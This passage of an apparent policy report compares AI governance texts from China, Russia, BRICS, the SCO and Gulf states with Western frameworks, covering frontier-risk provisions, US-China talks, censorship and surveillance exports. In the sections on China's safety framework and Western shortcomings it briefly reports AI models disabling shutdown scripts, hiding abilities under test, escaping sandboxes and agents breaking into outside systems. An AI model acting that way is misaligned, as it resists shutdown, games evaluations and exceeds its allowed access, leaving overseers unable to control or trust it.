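Even if all 79 votes for the draft came from the G77, at least 55 of the group's members did not support it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) had asked for travel support that April. Governments with small missions in New York evidently valued help with travel more than additional text about inclusion.

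Some of the opposition was surely to Russia itself, which has lost votes across the UN because of its war in Ukraine. China had asked for much the same thing in 2024 and negotiated until the United States could accept it. Russia got its text through the committee, but the text is of little use as agreed language for 2027 because 57 governments can point out that they never agreed to it.

### Huawei's new internet at the ITU

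Governments can also promote their positions less visibly through technical standards. Member states and companies can propose standards at the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, but only states can vote. By contrast, most internet protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where any engineer can take part and governments have no special standing. Many poorer countries copy ITU standards into national rules because writing their own is expensive, which is why China would like AI standards to go through the ITU.

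The best-documented attempt concerned the internet, not AI, but it shows the obstacles. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry presented a plan called New IP to the ITU's advisory group on standards. IP, the Internet Protocol, is the set of rules for sending data between devices. Huawei's engineers argued that IP could not guarantee the speed and timing that uses such as remote surgery would need. They wanted the ITU to plan a new design from the top down in its next four-year work programme.

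The IETF replied in March 2020 that the proposers had not shown why existing protocols could not adapt, and that a parallel effort would duplicate its work and could produce networks that do not connect properly. Other critics were more concerned about control, since network operators are often state-owned. The Financial Times reported that the design included a command that would let a central point cut off traffic from a given address. Huawei answered that the project was purely technical and open to engineers everywhere.

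The ITU never adopted New IP, even though a Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, led the agency throughout the debate. Its members could not agree to take up the work, and the plan had stalled by the end of 2020, although critics have since recognised parts of it in Chinese proposals under other names. When Zhao stepped down in 2022, the members, still voting under the rule of one state, one vote, chose an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

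## Do these frameworks address the risks of the most advanced AI?

The texts that these governments take to the UN, BRICS and the SCO are mostly about access to AI and equality between states, and contain much less on frontier risk. Nearly all of them endorse "safe" or "trustworthy" AI, but those words are too broad to show whether the drafters had frontier risk in mind. A more demanding test has four parts:

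- whether the text names catastrophic misuse, such as help with making biological weapons, or loss of human control over AI
- whether it asks developers to test a model before release
- whether it sets a threshold, meaning a level of danger at which development or release must stop
- whether it creates or names a body that checks

### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess frontier models before deploying them and to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and no outside body has to approve them.

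The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. Companies that sign must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, evaluate the model, usually with outside evaluators, and go ahead only if the risk stays within that limit. They also report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover under the Act from August 2026.

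The chapter is specific enough for a company to work from. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, used it as the main basis for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a policy for an imaginary developer.

| Text | Names catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Tests before release | Threshold that stops development or release | Body that checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
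| China: Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | In general terms: terrorist misuse, human control | Testing by level of risk | No | No |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework (2024–2026) | Yes, both | Yes, by developers | Registration (2024) and risk grades (2025), but no stopping point | Outside assessors and regulators' spot checks (2026), not mandatory |
| Russia: AI ethics code (2021) | Threats from "strong AI", undefined | Risk assessment, with outside review only in special cases | No | A commission without sanctions |
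| Saudi Arabia: AI Ethics Principles (2023) | No | Assessment of high-risk systems | Ban on some uses | The Saudi data and AI authority |
| UAE: AI charter (2024) | No | No | No | No |
| BRICS: Rio statement (2025) | No | Audits for bias only | No | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration (2026) | No | Shared benchmarks, optional | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | "Severe risks", left to companies to specify | Yes | Yes, set by each company | No |
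| EU code of practice (2025) | Yes, both | Yes | Yes, set by each company | European AI Office |

China's safety framework is the only non-Western text in the table that clearly names both dangers, but it is domestic guidance, and Chinese diplomats have not asked other governments to sign it. Among the texts open to foreign signatories, Russia's code comes closest because its clause on strong AI mentions threats from such systems.

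The Saudi authority's principles classify AI systems by risk and ban the highest-risk category. That category covers harmful uses such as social profiling, and would not obviously include a general-purpose model that can help someone make a pathogen.

The Emirati charter meets none of these criteria, but two Emirati organisations accepted stricter duties by signing the company commitments in Seoul. They were the AI company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the government institute behind the Falcon models. G42 also published its own thresholds for biological and cyber risks in February 2025. It probably found the commitments worth signing because it depends on American chips and Microsoft's investment.

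The test is somewhat unfair to declarations by heads of state, which do not normally include testing procedures. The 2023 Bletchley Park declaration also sets no thresholds and creates no checking body, but it does refer to possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models.

### The Rio clause on artificial general intelligence

Near the end of their 2025 statement, BRICS leaders included a short paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paragraph's heading calls for a "prudent approach". The leaders want AGI to be researched ethically and deployed responsibly, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth", especially in developing countries. They warn that if only a few actors hold AGI, it could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence".

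The leaders mention neither loss of control nor the use of AGI to make weapons. They treat the risk of AGI as depending on who owns the technology, and a reader could conclude that AGI would be safe if enough countries had it. Elsewhere in the statement, their examples of misuse are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They also refer to "long-term risks", which could cover almost anything, and want humans to keep ultimate authority over AI.

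The right policy depends on which danger governments are trying to address. If the main danger is concentration, they should spread the technology through open models and cheaper chips, but doing so can make misuse or loss of control worse, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the UAE endorsed both Bletchley's account of the dangers and Rio's, but none of them has explained which should take priority when the two conflict.

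Market concentration is a serious concern that Western experts share. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired after the Bletchley summit, lists it among the risks of AI, along with the global gap in AI research. The BRICS leaders could have named both concentration and the dangers of advanced AI without contradiction. Two members already had wording they could use, because Russian companies had written about the threats of strong AI in 2021, and Chinese experts had published a warning about AI seizing control ten months before the Rio summit.

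### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

That warning came from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. TC260 has issued a new version of its framework every September since 2024, and none of the three versions is binding.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". It also warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets and test models regularly, including in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside. It also recommends that the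 state register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but gives no figure for that threshold.

The 2024 text's measures against loss of control were limited. A table at the end matched each risk with technical countermeasures but listed only one for uncontrollable AI, emergency controls for systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields. Such controls would help an operator switch off a faulty system in a power station, but would do little about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

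TC260 treated the subject more seriously in version 2.0. It warned that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and then compete with humanity for control, according to passages translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). The committee proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The grades depend on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

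The committee proposed less on open models. It warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but its countermeasure was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called this unsatisfying but still thought it significant that an authoritative Chinese document had acknowledged the danger at all, given how much Chinese companies rely on open models.

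By September 2026, the committee could cite reports of real incidents in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The reports describe models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement and that its speed and direction may go beyond human control. The committee now wants agreed international rules for catastrophic risks, but it still calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

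Compliance is a weaker part of the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, described version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow. An expert in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, said companies are supposed to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, admitted that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails still had gaps that urgently needed filling.

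Voluntary guidance can become formal quickly in China. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grades. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines in May 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision.

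China also already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they release chatbots to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, covers the safety of these services, and most of the dangers it lists concern content and personal rights. Sheehan and Singer found that the main motive for China's binding AI rules had been to control politically sensitive content. So Chinese regulators have a procedure that could stop a dangerous model, but they built it mainly to deal with speech.

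### Why little of it reaches the texts China promotes

China could easily have promoted the framework abroad. TC260 presented the first version as a way to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, and officials published English translations of the first two versions. In the 2024 text, TC260 also suggested studying an "AI safety governance alliance" to give developing countries a stronger voice.

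Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience was Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They pointed out that the CAC released version 2.0 at China's own Cybersecurity Week. At the UN General Assembly a week later, China presented a different text, the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which they described as a relatively vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing.

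This may be partly because the CAC oversees the framework while the foreign ministry negotiates with other governments. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected the CAC to keep to its domestic system and let the planned international organisation represent China and its allies abroad.

Another reason is that the governments China wants to recruit ask for training, computing power and models. A long list of ways AI could escape control would not help China sell them its systems. A promise to stop at a threshold would also bind China far more than Laos or Lesotho. In a joint organisation, it would lead foreign governments to ask how Chinese laboratories had tested their models. China's own framework involves no such foreign scrutiny.

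Chinese officials are also suspicious of calls to slow AI development. According to a Straits Times headline, the state newspaper Global Times attacked such calls by the American AI company Anthropic as a "Cold War" tactic. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Some of Beijing's worry about frontier AI is therefore about American AI, and restricting Chinese companies would do little to address it.

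Some of the domestic concern has started to appear in China's diplomacy. In his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI to "always remain under human control". In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 names WAICO as a platform for coordinating rules and standards. But WAICO's founding agreement does not include model testing among the organization's functions, and members would have to agree to add it.

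### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

Several of these governments have signed texts that address frontier risk more specifically than any they have written for other countries. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but Russia did not.

In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that referred to models helping people make chemical or biological weapons and to models evading human oversight. The signatories, which included India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. China attended but did not sign, and Brazil did not sign either. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, eventually joined the separate company commitments.

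In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made their own safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments resemble the Seoul text on testing and transparency but don't include a promise to stop at a risk threshold.

China launched its counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called it a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but it has no clear authority over Chinese companies. The British institute, which tests models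 by agreement with their developers, cannot block a release either.

The most concrete results have come from individual members. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a risk framework with "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. The government's texts contain no such thresholds, and no regulator requires companies to respect the framework's red lines.

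Geopolitechs expected WAICO to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That would be a loss for safety testing, since CnAISDA at least includes laboratories that do it. India announced a network-based safety institute similar to CnAISDA in January 2025, but its early projects dealt mostly with issues such as bias and deepfakes.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

China discusses frontier risk more specifically with the United States than with the members of its own coalitions. The two governments held one round of talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed to resume them at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials supported resuming the talks because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

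On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). He kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials are an unusual choice for talks about AI safety, but they already had a working channel for talks with each other.

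Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week but did not reach a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). They did agree to continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

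EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a dialogue on "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, that would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight. Either side could also use a channel to send a rapid warning about a serious incident involving its models. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as serious or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

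These plans are at an early stage and would not stop a release, but they include discussion of testing before deployment, which goes further than any BRICS text. The arrangement excludes the other 37 signatories of WAICO, which fits poorly with China's argument that every country should have a say. Beijing may have had no wider forum available, since the US government has rejected global governance of AI and would probably refuse to hold such talks at the UN.

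### Development first, or cover for the builders?

Supporters say these frameworks lack safety provisions because most of the governments that sign build no frontier models, so a duty to test them would apply to nobody in Senegal or Tajikistan. Ministers with small budgets reasonably start with computing power, training and local languages. Some also suspect that Western talk of catastrophe is an excuse to keep powerful technology in a few rich countries, and the Rio clause on AGI reflects that suspicion.

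The weakness of this explanation is that a country can be harmed by a dangerous model it did not build. An engineered disease or an automated cyberattack on banks could reach countries that have never trained a model, and their health services and computer defences are often weaker. These countries have good reason to demand tests from the countries that build such systems. Kenya and Rwanda signed in Seoul, which suggests that governments without frontier models will accept language on frontier risk when others propose it.

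Critics can therefore argue that vague texts protect states that have models to release, an argument that fits China best. The British AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could bypass its testing sandbox, according to the Straits Times article. Kimi K3 is an open model, so users can run it themselves, outside the developer's control. TC260's framework shows that Chinese officials know what a fuller text would contain, but they leave most of it out of the documents they circulate abroad. The Rio text says governments would address risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which leaves Beijing free to decide how to do so.

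The evidence for deliberate evasion is incomplete, though. China published its warnings in English, signed the Bletchley Declaration and is now discussing pre-deployment assessment with its main rival. A government trying to hide the subject would not need to do any of this. A simpler explanation is that Chinese diplomats write what their partners will sign, and the result happens to suit Chinese companies. For Brazil, Indonesia and most African signatories, the development argument is more convincing because they have few AI developers to protect.

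### Where Western practice falls short

The same suspicion of vague texts applies to the United States, whose companies build the strongest models and whose government endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration's passage on security recognises the importance of secure systems, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks, along with the voluntary Trusted AI Commons. It names no particular danger and does not ask anyone to test a model before release. Britain and all 27 EU member states also endorsed the declaration, little more than two years after Bletchley.

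The Seoul commitments have also proved weaker in practice than on paper. The companies were due to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit in February 2025, but only 12 of the 20 had done so by that spring, by METR's count. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a full account of the safety tests. Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Google's AI laboratory published a third version of its policy in September 2025 and updated the page again in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third version as an expansion to cover more risks. That may well be accurate, but no outside body could have prevented the company from narrowing the policy instead.

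Binding rules are more advanced in Europe and in some American states. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though they still choose their own thresholds. The EU code also has gaps. Meta refused to sign it, and although the AI Act still applies to the company, it can try to comply in other ways.

Western laboratories have not shown that their controls are reliable either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate because the more restricted American ones were less useful, according to the Straits Times article. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that such incidents in both countries are a reason to slow the race and let companies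 and researchers share safety information directly. Bessent's proposed channel is between governments, and it is unclear whether laboratories in either country would have to report anything to it.

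## Do these frameworks give states more control over people and information?

Chinese and Russian officials often write that AI should stay under human control. Critics worry more about governments using AI to control people, and accuse these officials of putting state sovereignty ahead of individual rights in texts that other governments then endorse. They say this makes censorship and surveillance look like ordinary, responsible policy.

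In the opinion article *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators*, Dubow (2023) expected Russia to use its 2024 BRICS chairmanship to seek AI ethics standards that would protect authoritarian governments. Putin had just complained at the AI Journey conference that Western-trained chatbots reflect "norms of behavior, public policy, to which we object". What Dubow expected did not happen. BRICS leaders dealt with AI only briefly at Kazan and wrote a full statement on it a year later, under Brazil's chairmanship.

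### False content in the Rio statement

BRICS leaders warned in Rio that realistic fake text, images, audio and video could manipulate public opinion, undermine trust in public institutions and lead to "incitement of social unrest". They wanted tools to flag false content quickly, more media education, and clear ethical guidelines and regulations.

A censor could use this, since the leaders did not define false content, name who would flag it or provide for appeals. They mentioned privacy but not freedom of expression or surveillance. Chinese police detain people for online posts under a vague offence called "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", and Iranian courts jail people for "propaganda against the state". Officials in either country could describe such cases as preventing unrest.

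However, Brazil had its own reasons to worry about unrest. In January 2023, after months of false claims about the election, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The EU has similar concerns, and its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, elections and public security.

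The EU law also requires platforms to respect freedom of expression and lets users challenge the removal of a post. The Rio leaders wrote only that countries may set their own rules "while upholding fundamental rights". Their wording does not require censorship, but it would not hinder a government that already censors.

### Sovereignty and territorial integrity at Bishkek

SCO leaders were more open about protecting states. In the Chinese text of the Bishkek Declaration on the SCO's website, they opposed misusing AI to deliberately harm people's lives and health or to damage any state's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would damage a state's security, and few governments would defend one.

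It is harder to see how AI could damage territorial integrity except through words. A chatbot that describes Taiwan as a country or a flood of machine-written posts calling for a region's independence might qualify. This is an inference, since the leaders gave no examples. Several members face separatist movements, including India, whose prime minister signed the declaration with the other leaders, according to The Wire (2026).

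Other passages in the declaration support this reading. The leaders endorsed cyber sovereignty, as they had a year earlier in Tianjin, according to Digital Watch's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high on the agenda* (2025). They promised to fight separatism and extremism online, and CADE reports that they approved an information security plan for 2026 to 2028.

They also declared that offering satellite internet in a member state without permission violates international telecommunications law. That position has some legal basis, because an ITU board sided with Iran in 2023 in its complaint about the American service Starlink. But satellite links are one of the few ways to get online when a government shuts down the network, as Iran's has done during protests.

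The leaders reaffirmed that human rights are universal and indivisible, but rejected using them as a pretext for interfering in other countries' affairs. In the section on terrorism, they called stigmatising members' state bodies unacceptable and a breach of international law. A foreign government that criticised an SCO member's security service for mass surveillance could be accused of such stigmatising. The critics are therefore largely right about Bishkek, where the leaders were far more specific about the rights of states than about the rights of people.

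### The code of conduct of 2011 and 2015

SCO governments were promoting such ideas long before they wrote about AI. In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an international code of conduct for information security. In their covering letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 12 September 2011*, 2011), they argued that new technologies could threaten international stability and that states should agree on common rules as soon as possible.

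Much of the code resembles China's later AI initiative. It was voluntary and open to all states, offered help to developing countries, and opposed governments using their control of core technologies and supply chains against others. Its provisions on information went further than those in any of the AI texts. Governments would cooperate to curb incitement to terrorism, separatism or extremism, along with any information that threatened another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". People would be free to seek and share information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations", so any government could remove this freedom by passing a law.

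The sponsors submitted a revised code in January 2015 (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 January 2015*, 2015). Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined them, so all six founding members of the SCO now supported it. The sponsors replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such freedoms.

McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, written for the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, pointed out that the Code's sponsors mainly quoted the part of the Covenant that lists permitted restrictions on speech. They also left out the right to privacy, although it was prominent in the UN resolution they were drawing on. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the Covenant as requiring that restrictions be necessary and proportionate and not endanger the right itself. McKune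 thought the SCO states' broad controls on political content fell far short of that test.

She also described how the sponsors agreed on a plan within the SCO in 2007, reached a formal agreement in 2009, and then took the same ideas to the UN as the start of a wider consensus. China later cited the code when other governments accused it of hacking, as if proposing good rules were evidence of good behaviour. The AI texts could help their sponsors in the same way, even if nobody ever carries them out.

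The code did little to change international rules. In 2015 a UN group of government experts "noted" the proposal, according to the group's report on the Cyber Policy Portal. The General Assembly never adopted it, and in Bishkek SCO leaders were still calling for a code that everyone could accept.

Russia did better with a separate project, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024. Countries that join must help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, including some committed offline. This worries human rights groups because some governments treat criticism as a serious crime. But the negotiators ruled out any reading of the treaty that would permit suppressing human rights, and they let a country refuse help if it suspects political persecution. The Bishkek Declaration, which Russia and its partners negotiated among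 themselves, contains no comparable safeguards.

### What these governments do at home

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from producing content that incites subversion, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. According to Dubow, under the accompanying technical standard developers sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the sample is unacceptable, then test the model on thousands of queries containing banned keywords. A chatbot may refuse no more than 5 per cent of prompts on sensitive topics, so its developer has to train it to give acceptable answers rather than simply refuse.

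Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to label AI-made content, visibly and with hidden data that identifies the provider. The EU's AI Act has labelling rules too, which help people recognise fakes. In China, though, people must register online accounts under their real identity, so labels that help trace a video could also help police find whoever made it.

China's 2023 AI initiative asked suppliers to obey the laws of each country where they operate, but China does not ask other governments to adopt its own list of banned content. A Chinese company would apply Chinese censorship at home, Iranian censorship in Iran and far lighter rules in Brazil. This appeals to governments that disagree about what people should be allowed to read, because each can keep its own rules and expect foreign companies to follow them. Democracies also expect foreign companies to obey their laws,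 so the important difference is whether a country's courts can strike down a bad law.

Russia controls information mainly through its networks and criminal law. A 2019 law made telecoms operators install equipment that lets the regulator block or slow traffic directly, and since 2022 people have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. Police in Moscow use facial recognition in the metro, where they arrested Nikolay Glukhin in 2019 after he travelled with a cardboard figure of a detained activist. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia's AI ethics code covers only matters that the law does not already regulate, so it would not have helped him.

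The best-documented surveillance in the Gulf targets individuals. In 2016 Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to install Israeli spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner. An Emirati court later sentenced him to ten years in prison over social media posts. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack activists and journalists, and three of the former staff later paid about $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on information about users.

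The Saudi and Emirati AI principles both include privacy. They would have made no difference in these cases, which did not depend on AI.

### Does exported surveillance technology change governments?

Reporters and researchers have linked Chinese equipment to abuses in particular countries. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Economists and political scientists have used trade data to look for a general pattern beyond individual cases.

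Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, compiled records of 1,636 deals in facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021. They started with the 1,300 sources of a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, only 313 of which documented an actual deal, and then searched company websites and news reports. China made 250 export deals and the United States made 215. Germany came second to China in "smart city" systems, which link cameras and sensors across a city.

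The researchers then compared buyers of surveillance AI with buyers of other advanced technology, such as robots. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after adjusting for its other advanced exports and each buyer's wealth and distance. The margin of error is wide, at roughly 20 points either way. There was no such pattern in China's other advanced exports or in American sales of surveillance AI.

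Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest, but not more of other advanced technology. Their purchases of surveillance AI had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted the buying. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, which is the finding closest to the critics' charge. In the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers declined to interpret this as an effect of AI on institutions. In their view, a government seeking more political control both buys the cameras and weakens the elections. They found a similar but less certain pattern for American surveillance AI.

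Erin Carter and Brett Carter came closer to measuring an effect. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, they used data on 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017, worth more than $1.5 billion. To estimate what would have happened without Huawei, they compared each recipient with a combination of countries that had no Huawei project but had previously followed a similar path. Digital repression, such as internet shutdowns, blocked websites and arrests for online posts, increased in autocracies that received Huawei technology but did not increase systematically in recipient democracies, where courts, the press and campaign groups could resist.

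Some elected governments used Huawei technology for repression. Stanford CDDRL names India a world leader in shutting down the internet. Weakened democracies seem more likely than strong ones to impose shutdowns or monitor the media, but they rarely used the technology to block websites or arrest people for online activity.

| | Beraja and colleagues | Carter and Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Facial recognition and other surveillance AI | Huawei projects, almost all telecoms |
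| Period | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 |
| Do autocracies buy more? | Yes, from China | No, once other factors are considered |
| Link to repression | Purchases coincide with worse elections | More digital repression in autocracies |
| Main weakness | Relies on deals that companies or media made public | Many contracts are secret |

The two studies disagree about who buys, probably because they cover different products. Almost every government needs a phone network, but fewer need facial recognition. Huawei's network customers tended to be populous, poor countries that could use subsidised Chinese loans.

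Other researchers are more sceptical. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), combined trade and protest data and argued that existing studies substantially overstate how far China exports digital repression. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, accepted that governments had abused some Chinese systems but traced part of the alarm to untested assumptions. Bulelani Jili's study of Nairobi and Addis Ababa emphasised local demand. On that view, African officials buy these systems for their own purposes, and many would look for another supplier if China stopped selling.

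The evidence as a whole suggests that surveillance technology strengthens governments that already want to repress and face few checks, but not that AI ethics frameworks contributed. The studies' data end in 2017 and 2021, before China launched its AI initiative, and the buyers needed only a contract and often a loan. Frameworks could affect later sales by making them less embarrassing, but these studies cannot measure that.

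### UNESCO's ban and the exemptions in Western texts

China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have also endorsed UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, which rejects the practices their critics describe. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and all 193 members adopted it. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

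The Recommendation also supports national sovereignty over data, so a sovereignty clause alone is not a sign that a government wants to censor. But the Recommendation pairs that principle with detailed commitments on human rights, which the SCO leaders did not do.

Critics reply that the Recommendation is soft law and that governments do not describe their own systems as mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and reported in 2019 that the system flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. China adopted UNESCO's ban two years later, apparently without thinking that it applied to Xinjiang. Critics can still use the ban to hold Beijing to words it accepted.

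Western governments exempt themselves in a different way. In the preamble to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the signatories oppose using AI for repression, including through unlawful surveillance and censorship. Under Article 3, however, they need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. A government can therefore exempt its intelligence agencies, which are among the most capable users of surveillance AI.

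The treaty exempts national security activities, but they must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. For everything else that public authorities do with AI, member states must offer effective remedies, let people contest decisions and report within two years on what they have done. Enforcement is weak because the treaty relies mainly on reports and meetings, but its duties are more specific than those in any BRICS or SCO text.

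| Text | On information | On surveillance | On rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO states' code (2011) | Curb content that undermines stability | Nothing | Freedom within national law |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Protect freedom of expression | No mass surveillance or social scoring | Human rights law |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Protect people's ability to form opinions freely | Opposes unlawful surveillance; exempts national security | Binding duties and remedies |
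| BRICS Rio statement (2025) | Flag and regulate false content | Nothing | "Fundamental rights", without detail |
| SCO Bishkek Declaration (2026) | Cyber sovereignty; no use of AI against territorial integrity | Nothing | Universal, but no pretext for interference |

Democracies are also heavy users of this technology. The Carnegie Endowment's 2019 report, quoted in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. In Beraja and colleagues' data, mature democracies bought an average of 18 surveillance systems each, against fewer than 9 for other countries, mostly because mature democracies are richer. The spyware used against Mansoor came from Israel, and the hackers who worked for the UAE had learned their skills in American agencies. For this reason, *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet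 nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that AI simply favours autocracies.

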